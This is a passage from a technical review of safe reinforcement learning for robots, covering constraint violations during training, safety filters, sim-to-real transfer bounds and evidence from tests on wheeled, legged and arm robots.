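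The most detailed ASCPO test used the swimmer suite with one hazard and ran 50 episodes from each of five starting positions. If none of the 250 episodes had a violation, the average violation rate across the five positions could still be 1.2 percent, and the rate for any one position could still be 5.8 percent. More episodes from the same positions would make these estimates more precise but would not measure the violation rate from other starting positions.

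A policy that averages one disaster per 10,000 episodes has a 95 percent chance of completing 500 episodes without one. Comparing more algorithms or benchmark suites does not help estimate that rate, because it is specific to one policy in one environment.

A much larger test is practical in simulation. At 120 steps each, 30,000 episodes take 3.6 million steps, fewer than the 6 million that Zhao and colleagues used to train most of their policies. Testing a finished policy down to a violation rate of one in 10,000 would take about four hours at the speed of their training runs.

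## Violations while the robot is still learning

The results so far mostly describe policies at the end of training. On a physical robot, the earlier rollouts matter too, because any of them can damage the machine or hurt someone. CPO offers some protection during training because it explores with the current iterate, whose expected cost it bounds. But the bound limits an average, so individual violations can still occur, and it does not apply to the first policy, which may be unsafe.

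### A budget of 150,000 unsafe steps

Suppose training consists of 200 updates with 30 episodes each, every episode lasts 1,000 steps, and the limit allows an average of 25 unsafe steps per episode. If every iterate exactly meets the limit, the expected number of unsafe steps during training is

$$200\times30\times25=150{,}000$$

out of 6 million. At 50 decisions per second, the robot would train for about 33 hours and spend 50 minutes of that time in hazard zones. Every iterate would have been feasible, and CPO's slack would allow even more.

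An unsafe first policy adds more violations. Suppose a newly initialised network averages 200 unsafe steps per episode, and CPO's recovery steps bring the average down evenly to 25 over the first ten batches. Those 300 episodes would contain about 34,000 unsafe steps, whereas a limit of 25 per episode allows 7,500. CPO can't prevent the violations in the first batch, because only the rollouts show that the policy is unsafe.

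### Why safety from the first step needs prior knowledge

Imagine two warehouses, each with a dark patch on the floor between the robot and its goal. The patch is a stain in one warehouse and an open shaft in the other. The robot's sensors give the same readings in both until it drives onto the patch.

Up to that moment, any learning algorithm has the same data in both warehouses, so it sends the robot onto the patch with the same probability $p$. If $p$ is above zero, the robot in the second warehouse falls with probability $p$, which breaks a hard constraint. If $p$ is zero, the robot is safe in both but never discovers the short route in the first. Even avoiding everything untried does not guarantee safety in general, because at the first step the robot has tried nothing, and standing still can be fatal, for example on a railway crossing. The algorithm therefore needs outside information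 that rules out the shaft, or at least identifies one safe action.

A weaker guarantee is possible if the robot can survive some violations. *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an algorithm whose policies may be unsafe during an initial estimation phase. With high probability, all later policies satisfy the constraints, so the bound on total violation does not grow with the length of training. The guarantee is useful for a robot that brushes against boxes while it learns, but not for one that may fall down a shaft.

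In their survey of state-wise safety, Zhao and colleagues list what each method assumes. The main kinds of knowledge are:

- A model of the dynamics, meaning equations for how the robot moves. One method uses them to calculate in advance where each planned trajectory could take the robot, and then lets it choose only among safe plans.
- A simulator that the algorithm can query. The equations may be unknown, but the algorithm can try an action in simulation before the robot executes it.
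- Smoothness bounds, which limit how much the outcome can change when the state or action changes slightly.
- A known safe starting policy, from which the robot can explore gradually.

Smoothness bounds let a robot use the results of actions it has tried to judge whether untried ones are safe. Suppose it has found that it can stop within 0.2 metres from a speed of 0.5 m/s, and an engineer knows that the stopping distance rises by at most 1 metre for each extra metre per second. The robot can then stop within 0.3 metres from 0.6 m/s, so it can safely test that speed with 0.4 metres of free space. The bound rules out the possibility that a small change in speed makes braking fail completely.

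In 2017, Berkenkamp and colleagues combined smoothness bounds with a safe starting policy. Their algorithm estimates the region in which the policy is safe, collects data where its model is least certain inside that region, and enlarges the region as the model improves. Zhao and colleagues report that the algorithm trained a neural network to balance a simulated pendulum without ever letting it fall.

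Such knowledge is often hard to get. Zhao and colleagues note that exact equations are rarely available and that engineers struggle to verify smoothness. Recorded data can replace some of this knowledge, but one method in their survey needs samples from a grid over the whole state space. With ten values per dimension, that means 1,000 samples for a three-dimensional state and ten billion for a ten-dimensional one. Safety guarantees based on a learned model are also usually only probabilistic.

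### Cost regret and a trust region of safe policies

Constrained Trust Region Policy Optimization (C-TRPO), the algorithm of Milosevic and colleagues, requires much less prior knowledge and has a more modest aim. Its barrier term is meant to keep every policy in the trust region within the limit on expected cost.

The barrier affects updates well before the policy reaches its cost limit. Let $x$ be the current policy's margin below the limit and $A$ the predicted change in its cost. With the barrier function Milosevic and colleagues used in their experiments, a small policy change uses about $\beta A^2/(2x)$ of the allowance $\delta$, where $\beta$ is the barrier's weight. At their setting of $\beta=1$, and with $\delta=0.01$, one update can raise the predicted cost by at most about 0.32 when the margin is 5, and about 0.14 when it is 1. CPO's cost constraint would allow rises of 5 and 1,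 although the trust region may prevent changes that large.

To measure safety during training, Milosevic and colleagues use the cost regret, which for a single constraint is

$$\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\max\big(0,\;J_C(\pi_k)-d\big)$$

where $K$ is the number of updates. Only the excess over the limit counts, and safe iterates can't cancel out unsafe ones. If the limit is 25 and successive iterates have costs of 20, 30, 40 and 10, the regret is $0+5+15+0=20$, even though the average cost is exactly 25.

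The experiments trained ten algorithms on eight Safety Gymnasium tasks for 10 million steps, with five seeds each. The table compares C-TRPO with CPO and P3O, whose training objective subtracts a penalty when the cost exceeds the limit.

| Task | Cost regret, CPO | Cost regret, C-TRPO | Cost regret, P3O |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant Velocity | 1,324 | 244 | 11 |
| HalfCheetah Velocity | 1,142 | 105 | 228 |
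| Hopper Velocity | 3,568 | 1,056 | 14 |
| Humanoid Velocity | 117 | 186 | 0 |
| Racecar Circle | 2,247 | 1,466 | 1,368 |
| Point Goal | 2,532 | 2,460 | 1,215 |
| Point Push | 2,701 | 2,626 | 832 |
| Car Button | 6,067 | 6,300 | 12,134 |

C-TRPO had lower regret than CPO in six of the eight tasks. The improvement was large for three of the four running robots, which have to stay below a speed limit. In Point Goal, Point Push and Car Button, the two algorithms' regret differed by less than 4 percent. Their final rewards were similar in most tasks, so C-TRPO's lower regret did not usually come from learning less. P3O often had even lower regret but sometimes earned only a small fraction of the others' reward. In Racecar Circle, it earned 0.9, compared with about 30 for the other two.

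Part of C-TRPO's advantage could have come from its rule of reducing cost to 80 percent of the limit after a violation. Milosevic and colleagues checked this by giving CPO the same rule. CPO's regret fell, but C-TRPO had lower regret even without the rule, so the barrier itself also helped. In another test, adding noise to the cost estimates raised C-TRPO's regret, as expected for a method that must predict how close a policy is to its limit.

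Cost regret can be zero in a training run with many violations, as in the run with 150,000 unsafe steps, where no iterate exceeds the limit. Measured regret can also be positive when the true regret is zero. If an iterate's expected cost equals the limit and the batch average has a standard error of 5, the measured excess averages about 2 per update, since positive errors count and negative ones do not. Over 500 updates, this alone would produce a measured regret of about 1,000. Methods that stay well below the limit, as P3O often did, are less affected.

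### When violations happen

A policy that meets its cost limit when training ends may have exceeded it during much of the training. In *CRAX*, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) measured the average excess over a cost limit of 25 during training, as a fraction of that limit. They ran each algorithm ten times for 500 million steps on eight simulated tasks. They reported this measure for P3O, FOCOPS and two Lagrangian methods, but did not test CPO.

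In a task where a humanoid must run below a speed limit, every method except FOCOPS exceeded the cost limit during training, although all four met it at the end. FOCOPS barely learned the task, so staying within the limit was not much of an achievement. The Lagrangian method with PID control exceeded the limit less than the ordinary version did on every task where either went over it, which fits Achiam's reasons for turning to PID control.

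In Point Push and Point Circle, every method noticeably exceeded the limit. Tomilin and colleagues explain that a robot must discover which behaviours are unsafe before it can avoid them. The dark patch in the warehouse is an extreme case of this problem.

P3O's results show how much these records depend on the setup. Milosevic and colleagues measured zero cost regret for P3O on the humanoid speed task. In the related CRAX task, its average excess was larger than the cost limit itself, and it had the highest excess of the four methods on every task where they differed except Point Circle. The two studies used different simulators and training lengths, and they also describe the algorithm differently. Milosevic and colleagues describe a penalty with a preset weight, while the CRAX version increases the weight after violations. A good training record for one implementation is therefore weak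 evidence about another.

Results also depend on which part of training a study measures. *CSPO* (2026) reports how often an algorithm's average cost exceeds the limit and how quickly the algorithm recovers, and its method recovered faster than Lagrangian baselines. But the frequency measure leaves out the first 30 percent of training, when a robot has the least experience. *Kernel-Based Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) counts individual violations and records the point by which 90 percent of them had occurred. Violations became much less frequent later in training, so a measurement that starts late can miss many of them.

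### Filtering every action

A safety filter uses prior knowledge to prevent violations one action at a time. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that a perfect filter does not reduce the reward a robot can eventually earn, although many researchers have assumed that filtering interferes with learning.

A perfect filter uses the largest set of states from which the robot can remain safe forever. A car heading for a wall has left this set once it can no longer stop or turn in time, even if the wall is still metres away. The filter replaces any action that could take the robot out of this set and leaves the rest unchanged.

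The proof treats the filter as part of the environment. The robot then acts safely under any policy, and safe policies behave as they would without the filter because it leaves their actions unchanged. The best policy in the filtered environment therefore achieves as much reward as the best safe policy without a filter. The result requires that every episode start inside the safe set and that the same filter stay in place after training. It concerns the eventual reward, not how quickly the robot learns.

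Oh and colleagues tested two imperfect filters on a simulated car, with five training runs each. One used a neural network to judge whether the car was safe. The other simulated the proposed action, followed by a learned fallback policy, and allowed the action only if the simulated car reached a known safe state, such as standing still.

The simulation-based filter prevented every violation in both tasks. The neural network made errors that allowed some violations, but fewer than occurred with CPO or with an unconstrained algorithm that ended each episode at the first violation. CPO had the most violations in the goal task, over 100,000 steps, and the second most in the circle task, over 150,000. The comparison is somewhat unfair to CPO, since its constraint permits some cost.

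Policies trained with the filters matched or exceeded the final reward of both baselines. In the circle task, the simulation-based filter also made learning faster. That task rewards high speed inside a walled area, so an unfiltered car wastes much of its training on crashes. The simulator could predict these crashes reliably because the car was simulated, but a physical robot has no exact copy of its surroundings.

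### Training with a filter and removing it afterwards

S-3PO, the algorithm from *Learn With Imagination*, uses a filter during training and is meant to produce a policy that is safe without one. This would be useful if a detailed simulator is available in the laboratory but needs too much computing power to run on the robot.

The filter, the Implicit Safe Set Algorithm (ISSA), calculates a safety index $\phi$ from the distance to an obstacle and how that distance is changing. A positive index means danger. For each proposed action $a_t$, the filter uses the simulator to predict the index one step later. If the current index is zero or lower, the next one must be too. If the current index is positive, it must fall by at least a set amount but may stay positive. When an action fails this test, the filter searches for the closest action that passes, $a_t^*$.

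S-3PO then charges the policy for the harm that the filter prevented. With $f(s,a)$ for the state that follows action $a$ in state $s$, the "imaginary cost" is

$$\Delta\phi_t=\phi\big(f(s_t,a_t)\big)-\phi\big(f(s_t,a_t^*)\big)$$

If the proposed action would raise the index to 0.4 and the corrected one brings it to 0, the imaginary cost is 0.4. S-3PO uses SCPO's update to limit the expected maximum of this cost to zero. In a test with four hazards, this worked better than penalizing the size of the correction. One likely reason is that a very small correction can prevent a collision when the robot is close to an obstacle.

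Removing the filter is safe if it never changes an action, because the robot then behaves the same way with or without it. In that case, a lemma in *Learn With Imagination* shows that zero imaginary cost is equivalent to zero violations. After even one correction, the filtered and unfiltered robots can follow different paths, and the lemma no longer applies. With a point robot and eight hazards, the filter still intervened in about 3.4 percent of steps at the end of training.

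ISSA's own guarantee also requires that the simulator match reality exactly, that the robot be a mobile platform on a flat surface with full control over its acceleration and turning within known limits, and that the time between decisions be close to zero. At most one obstacle may threaten the robot at any time. The experiments nevertheless include walking robots and suites with eight obstacles.

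#### What the S-3PO tests found

The tests cover nine suites with two seeds each. The table gives episode costs at the end of training in six of them. The "Filter only" version uses ISSA but ignores the imaginary cost, and SCPO never uses a filter.

| Suite | S-3PO with filter | S-3PO without filter | Filter only, with filter | Filter only, without filter | SCPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point, 4 hazards | 0.0000 | 0.0000 | 0.0135 | 0.0712 | 0.0523 |
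| Point, 8 hazards | 0.0000 | 0.1710 | 0.0152 | 0.0865 | 0.0703 |
| Point, 8 pillars | 0.0000 | 0.0147 | 0.0709 | 0.6910 | 0.2589 |
| Swimmer, 1 hazard | 0.0001 | 0.0313 | 0.0000 | 0.2595 | 0.3919 |
| Ant, 1 hazard | 0.0000 | 0.0000 | 0.3516 | 0.3831 | 0.2384 |
| Walker, 1 hazard | 0.2665 | 0.3437 | 0.2060 | 0.3544 | 0.1423 |

With its filter on, S-3PO ended training with almost zero cost in all nine suites except the two-legged walker. Without the filter, its cost was lower than SCPO's in six suites, but more than twice SCPO's in the suite with eight hazards. On the walker, its unfiltered cost was higher than that of unconstrained TRPO (0.2395). Safety also reduced the reward in some suites. With eight pillars, S-3PO's return without the filter was 2.03, compared with 2.42 for SCPO.

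*Learn With Imagination* describes these results as zero violations during training, but its own cost rates, averaged over all of training, contradict this. With eight pillars, the rate was 0.0002 per step. Each step of contact has a cost of 1, so 6 million training steps would include about 1,200 steps of contact. Unconstrained TRPO's rate was 100 times higher, so S-3PO still made training much safer.

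These cost rates may also leave out many unfiltered steps. After each of the 200 rounds of training, the experimenters tested the policy for 10,000 steps without the filter, or 2 million steps in total. These tests are harmless in a simulator, but an engineer training a physical robot would have to run them elsewhere.

The ant's results suggest that the imaginary cost can help even when the filter does not work well. With the filter alone, the ant had a final cost of 0.35, almost the same as unconstrained TRPO's 0.36. With S-3PO, its cost fell to zero and the filter hardly ever intervened. The trained ant was apparently safe mostly because its policy had learned to avoid hazards.

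### What a filter costs

A filter can allow violations when its model is wrong. Suppose a robot moves at 2 m/s and its filter is designed for braking at 5 m/s², which gives a stopping distance of 0.4 metres. On a wet floor the robot can brake at only 2.5 m/s² and needs 0.8 metres. If the filter starts braking 0.4 metres from a person, the robot hits them at about 1.4 m/s.

The engineer can instead guard against model error by assuming that the floor is always wet. The filter then prevents this collision but brakes too early on dry floors, so the robot may be unable to work quickly in narrow aisles. The theorem of Oh and colleagues also no longer applies, because this more conservative filter blocks some safe actions.

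*Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives an experimental example using CartPole, a simulated cart that balances a pole. Without a term that discourages unnecessary corrections, the learned filter still prevented failures well, but the cart did its task less well. Zhao and colleagues describe a related problem in which corrections distort the reward signal. If a robot proposes a dangerous turn and the filter replaces it with a safe one, the reward reflects an action that the policy did not choose.

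The training program must account for the safety filter's corrections to the policy's actions. *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) explains that an on-policy algorithm, which learns only from the current policy's rollouts, must record the action that the policy proposed. CPO is on-policy. An off-policy algorithm, which can learn from other data, may instead record the corrected action as if an expert had demonstrated it.

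A policy can also come to depend on its filter. If the filter prevents a collision every time the robot drives at a pillar, training doesn't discourage the robot from doing it. In the filter-only results for the swimmer, for example, the cost was zero while the filter was on and 0.26 without it. S-3PO reduced the unfiltered cost to 0.03.

The simplest remedy is to keep the filter on after training. *Safety Filtering While Training* assumes that engineers will do this, so dependence on the filter is not a problem there. In *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026), robots play competitive games with the same filter during and after training, and their policies learn strategies that avoid unnecessary corrections. S-3PO's results also support keeping the filter where possible, since its cost with the filter was no higher than without it in all nine suites.

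### When the environment changes

CPO predicts a new policy's cost from old rollouts, so the prediction is valid only if the robot and its surroundings still behave as they did when those rollouts were collected. If a walking robot loses a leg, a policy that was safe before may become unsafe, and CPO cannot account for the damage until it has new data.

*Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez et al., 2026) tested this situation in simulation. Two robots, the running HalfCheetah and a four-legged ant, had to stay below a speed limit while losing and regaining legs every million steps. A robot arm had to close a faucet, push a button and close a drawer without tipping over a coffee mug. Its task changed every 2 million steps, and the sequence then repeated. The experiments gave each algorithm the timing of every change and trained it with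 five seeds.

CPO had fewer violations than PPO, a standard algorithm without constraints. Its total training cost was about 7 percent of PPO's for HalfCheetah and 10 percent for the ant, but 61 percent for the arm. When the arm switched from the faucet to the button, CPO's violations rose sharply. They rose again when the arm returned to the button, even though it had already learned that task and the rule about the mug had not changed. Coursey and colleagues attribute this to catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses old skills as it learns new ones.

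The paper's own algorithm, Safe EWC, subtracts a multiple of the cost from the reward and discourages changes to the network parameters that mattered most in earlier tasks. It avoided the jump in violations, and its total cost was about 36 percent of CPO's on the arm tasks. But the arm succeeded in only 14 percent of attempts, compared with 85 percent under CPO. An arm that rarely reaches the button is less likely to knock over a mug on the way. A PID Lagrangian method had the lowest cost and succeeded in just 1 percent of attempts.

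The speed-limit tasks have a similar weakness, because a robot that runs badly seldom runs too fast. One method that replayed old experience had a total cost of only 667 on HalfCheetah, but its final reward was about a quarter of PPO's. Safe EWC's results are more convincing, because it had a lower total cost than CPO with both robots, and its reward was slightly higher for HalfCheetah and about equal for the ant.

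In *Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026), violations also came in bursts when the learner met unfamiliar conditions. The paper's method predicts a coming change and checks whether the learner can adapt within a set time. It had fewer violations than the alternatives early in training, but the difference shrank later.

A filter's model can become outdated too. After a brake wears out or a leg breaks, the filter may approve actions that are no longer safe. Zhao and colleagues suggest detecting model errors and correcting the model continually, even after training has converged. Until the correction is complete, the robot needs a fallback that is safe under both the old and the new conditions, such as slowing down before the filter's stopping distances become wrong.

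## Evidence from physical robots

Moving a policy from a simulator to a real robot also changes its environment, and the change happens all at once, at the first step. Engineers still train most policies in simulation, because crashes there do no harm and experience is easy to collect. On hardware, the important questions are whether a limit that held in the simulator still holds and what protects the robot if it keeps learning.

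### Why a bound does not carry over to the robot

CPO's bound compares two policies in one environment. A simulator and a robot respond differently to the same action, so even an unchanged policy can have a different expected cost on the robot.

Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*, bound that difference. In this report's notation, with $C_{\max}$ for the largest possible cost of a step, their result gives

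$$J_C^{\text{real}}(\pi)\le J_C^{\text{sim}}(\pi)+\frac{C_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\Big(\varepsilon_0+\frac{\gamma\,\varepsilon_T}{1-\gamma}\Big)$$

Here $\varepsilon_0$ is the total variation distance between the real and simulated starting positions, and $\varepsilon_T$ is the average distance between the real and simulated next states over the situations the policy meets in the simulator. At $\gamma=0.99$, with identical starting positions and costs of at most 1 per step, an $\varepsilon_T$ of 0.001 adds at most 9.9 to the expected cost. An $\varepsilon_T$ of 0.01 adds at most 99, and the maximum possible cost for any policy is 100.

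Total variation distance can also overstate small simulator errors. If the robot and simulator are both deterministic, the distance is 1 whether their next positions differ by a millimetre or a metre. *SPiDR* (As, Qu et al., 2025) instead uses the Wasserstein distance, which accounts for how far apart the next states are. If the expected future cost rises by at most 5 per metre and the simulator is off by a millimetre at each step, the paper's bound on the extra cost is about 0.5. But the limit of 5 per metre is a property of the real robot that nobody knows before running it, and there may be no such limit if the cost jumps from 0 to 1 at the edge of a hazard.

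### A robot that needs more room to stop

A robot drives towards a hazard zone at 1.5 m/s. In simulation it can brake at 3 m/s², so it needs $v^2/2a=0.375$ metres to stop. The policy has learned to start braking 0.4 metres from the edge, so the simulated robot always stops 2.5 centimetres short.

The real robot brakes at only 2.5 m/s², so it needs 0.45 metres to stop. Its motors also respond 50 milliseconds late, which adds another 0.075 metres. This delay is realistic for cheap hardware. *Reinforcement Learning on Cost-Constrained Quadrupedal Hardware* (Weddington, Ölveczky and Baccus, 2026) reports a measured delay of more than 50 milliseconds on the Mini Pupper 2, a small four-legged robot. "Cost-constrained" in the title refers to the robot's price.

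| | Simulator | Real robot |
|---|---|---|
| Distance covered before the brakes respond | 0 m | 0.075 m |
| Braking distance | 0.375 m | 0.45 m |
| Total | 0.375 m | 0.525 m |
| Final position, relative to the edge | 0.025 m outside | 0.125 m inside |

The robot crosses the edge at about 0.8 m/s and takes another 0.3 seconds to stop, which is 16 steps at 50 decisions per second. This overrun happens in every episode, so with a cost of 1 per step in the hazard, the expected cost rises from zero to at least 16. Either error alone would have taken the robot 5 centimetres over the edge.

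A stricter form of constraint would not have helped. In the simulator, this policy has a maximum state-wise cost of zero, a CVaR of zero and no chance of a violation, so it would satisfy the limits in SCPO and Canary as well as the one in CPO. Even a million test episodes in the same simulator would not reveal the problem.

### Policies trained in simulation and run on a robot

The usual remedy is domain randomisation, which trains the policy on many simulated robots with different properties, such as mass or motor strength. The constraint then normally limits the average cost over all of them. If one simulated robot in 20 stops as badly as the real one, at a cost of 16 per episode, and the others cost nothing, the average is 0.8 and the policy meets a limit of 1. However, someone who owns a robot like the bad one gets a cost of 16 in every episode.

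As and colleagues observed this kind of failure on two machines, a remote-controlled race car and the four-legged Unitree Go1. The car had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles. The Go1 had to follow speed and turning commands, with a cost of 1 whenever any joint went beyond 75 percent of its range. Both tasks limited the expected total cost. They ran five trials on the car and ten on the Go1. Policies trained with plain domain randomisation met the limit in simulation but greatly exceeded it on both robots.

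The paper's own method, SPiDR, adds a penalty to the cost wherever the simulated robots' next states differ. In the braking example, simulated robots with different brakes would differ most when the policy brakes hard, so the policy would learn to slow down earlier. SPiDR kept the cost within the limit on both robots, and the Go1 did not fall in any of its SPiDR trials. With RAMU, an earlier method for handling model error, the Go1 followed the commands in about 12 percent of trials and fell in the rest, though RAMU's training did not include domain randomisation.

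This result is limited because the penalty can only reflect errors on which the simulated robots differ. If all of them leave out the motor delay, the policy receives no penalty for ignoring it. The proof includes a separate term for such a shared error, but the program cannot measure it. The final measurements are also not an independent test, because As and colleagues chose the weight of the penalty on the real robots. They started with a large weight and reduced it until the measured cost came close to the limit. The first run can be safe under this procedure if the initial weight is large enough.

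A simpler approach is to train in simulation with a lower cost limit than the real one, leaving the difference as a margin. On the race car, the real cost still exceeded its limit even when the simulated limit was zero. The learning algorithm never reached zero cost in the simulator, a difficulty that CPO and PPO-Lagrangian also had in Safety Gym.

#### CPO and TRC on a wheeled robot

Kim and Oh tested CPO on a physical robot. They trained it in simulation alongside TRC, their CVaR method, and WCSAC, a Lagrangian method that also limits CVaR. They then ran each policy, without further training, for ten episodes on a Jackal, a small wheeled robot, which had to reach a goal among obstacles and walls.

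| Method | Limit applies to | Episodes that hit an obstacle | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRC | CVaR of total cost | 0 of 10 | 12.5 |
| CPO | Expected total cost | 4 of 10 | 3.2 |
| WCSAC | CVaR of total cost | 0 of 10 | −0.6 |

WCSAC's clean record is weak evidence, since a negative reward means the robot made no net progress towards its goals. TRC's is stronger because the robot also did its task. The one protection outside the learned policy was that the robot could not reverse, because its laser scanner covered only 270 degrees.

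If TRC and CPO had the same true collision rate, CPO would have all four collisions about 4 percent of the time. The difference is therefore probably real, but it is weak evidence that expected-cost limits transfer badly. CPO also had many violations in the simulator, even though Kim and Oh trained it at three different limits and reported the best result. Its collisions may have come partly from poor training and partly from differences between the simulator and the robot.

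*Efficient Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Trust Region Conditional Value at Risk* (2023) reports a second Jackal test, which counted a failure whenever the robot came within 0.2 metres of an obstacle. TRC and a variant that reuses old data had no failures in ten episodes each, while CPO again had a failure. SCPO and ASCPO were tested only in simulation, so neither Jackal test provides evidence about limits on the maximum state-wise cost.

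#### Walking robots

Constrained learning is now fairly common on legged robots, though often for reasons other than safety. *Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints* (2023) covers six four-legged robots and one biped, in simulation and the real world, and presents constraints mainly as a way to save engineers from tuning a complicated reward. A robot that walks well under such a method shows that the controller works, but not how often a joint exceeded its limit.

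*Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Unstable Point-Feet Bipedal Locomotion* (2025) describes a policy that was transferred directly from simulation to Bolt, a two-legged robot. The constraints limit the probability of a violation at a randomly chosen step, with early steps weighted more, so each is a rescaled expected-cost limit with a binary cost. At a limit of 1 percent, a robot making 50 decisions per second could have a violation every two seconds and still meet the limit. The training method, *CaT* (2024), treats violations as reasons to end an episode, so the policy loses future reward.

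Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Whole-Body Constrained Learning for Legged Locomotion via Hierarchical Optimization*, use a model-based layer outside the policy to turn its output into motion subject to hard and soft constraints. Engineers can add constraints at deployment. The team tested the method on a six-legged robot on stairs and snow-covered slopes. The layer can enforce a torque limit exactly, but on a slippery slope it still depends on its model of the ground.

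### Learning on the robot itself

*Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Constraint Manifold* (2024) provides the most detailed record of learning on a real machine. It describes a KUKA arm that learned to hit an air-hockey puck into a goal. The arm trained first in a simulator, where it scored on 87 percent of its shots. On the real table it scored on 12 percent at first, and on 71 percent after 3,000 episodes of further learning, which took about 24 hours. A second robot put the puck back after each shot.

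The protection came from ATACOM, a controller between the policy and the motors. For every limit, such as the arm's lowest safe height above the table, ATACOM tracks the remaining distance. As that distance shrinks, it scales down motion towards the limit without restricting motion along it. The limits apply at every step, whatever action the policy outputs, including during random exploration. In six evaluations of 100 shots each, the largest violation was close to zero.

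This is strong evidence that a robot can explore for a whole day under state-wise limits, and ATACOM comes much closer to a hard constraint than CPO does. But ATACOM needs an accurate model of the arm, so it faces another form of the braking problem. In a simulated version of the task, the researchers gave ATACOM wrong values for the arm's top speed. Underestimating the speed generally led to fewer violations and weaker shots, while overestimating it led to more violations because the arm could not make the corrections in time. Even with the right value, 0.1 percent of training episodes had a violation, which would be about three in 3,000 episodes.

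The air-hockey table is also stationary. In a simpler simulation, ten obstacles moved in fixed patterns at up to 1.5 times the robot's speed. ATACOM reached the target safely in 87 percent of episodes when given the obstacles' exact speeds, and in 24 percent when it treated them as stationary. *Directional Constraints for Efficient Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) evaluates an extension, ATACOM-DC, on three simulated tasks, so it provides no evidence from physical robots.

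#### Falling back on a safe policy

*Recovery RL* (2020) trains a separate recovery policy that takes over when a violation becomes likely. This policy learns partly from recorded data that already contain violations, so the robot has to commit fewer of its own.

*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) adds a guarantee that, with high probability, the expected cost stays within the limit in every training episode. Its algorithm, SOOPER, tracks the cost so far in each episode and makes a pessimistic estimate of what the cautious policy would still incur after the next action. If the limit is 10 and the robot has already incurred 4, the learner may act when the estimate is 5, but the cautious policy takes over when it is 7.

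In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) sample several possible models of the robot and require the policy to meet the cost limit in each one. This is stricter than limiting the average cost across models, so the policy with a cost of 16 on one simulated robot in 20 would fail if the sample included that robot.

Both papers report safe learning on real hardware as well as in simulation. Their guarantees limit only the expected cumulative cost, so they permit a rare disaster. The guarantees also assume a known bound on how wrong the initial model can be, and a policy that is safe for every robot within that bound. An engineer who had never measured the motor delay might set the bound too low, and the guarantees would not apply.

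#### Simple rules and real collisions

Some recent work on physical robots does not use constrained learning. *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses geometric rules instead of CMDPs and safety filters, on the grounds that these often need complex set-ups. Geometric rules are easy to inspect, but someone has to think of them in advance.

In *Scaling Online Exploration for Robot Agents* (2026), an AI agent that writes programs for robots learned many of its rules only after making the mistakes they were meant to prevent. After one robot swung the rear of its base into a cabinet, the agent began checking the area that every turn would sweep. When the same robot overloaded a wrist while lifting a bucket and stopped, a human operator had to suggest standing up first. After a second robot, an arm, hit a camera with its elbow, the agent kept it away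 from the cameras. Learning this way is acceptable when the mistake is as minor as bumping a camera, but it cannot prevent a robot's first fall down an open shaft.

### How much a few trials can establish

Ten episodes without a collision, as in TRC's test on the Jackal, are consistent with a true collision rate of up to 26 percent at 95 percent confidence. With five trials and no failures, the upper bound is 45 percent. Pooling TRC's two Jackal tests gives 20 episodes without a failure and a bound of 14 percent, but the tests used different courses and defined failure differently. So few trials can reveal a bad policy, as they did with CPO, but they cannot show that a policy is safe enough to work near people.

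Larger tests are possible where a machine can reset itself. The air-hockey episodes took about 29 seconds each. At that pace, 3,000 episodes with a fixed policy would take about a day and, if none had a violation, would rule out violation rates above 0.1 percent. Ruling out rates above 0.01 percent would take about ten days. The result would hold only for that arm and table in their present condition, so a worn brake or a new floor would require another test.

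Running an untested policy is risky, so Tangri and Calliess's method, Dejavu, first evaluates the new policy using only rollouts of an old, safe one on the real system. If the new policy is 1.5 times as likely as the old one to choose an action, the costs that follow count 1.5 times as much, and these weights multiply from step to step. Dejavu computes an upper confidence bound on the new policy's expected cost and deploys the policy only when the bound is below the limit. Candidates produced with a poor simulator take longer to pass or never do, but the simulator's quality does not affect the guarantee.

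The method requires the new policy to resemble the old one, because the weights multiply across steps. A weight of 1.1 at each of 100 steps gives almost 14,000, and one such episode would dominate the estimate. The method also assumes that the robot's dynamics stay fixed. So far its tests have used pairs of simulators, one representing the real world and the other made deliberately too optimistic. Dejavu kept its deployed policies within the limit on all three tasks. CPO, which learned directly in the simulator representing the real world, earned the most reward but often exceeded the limit.
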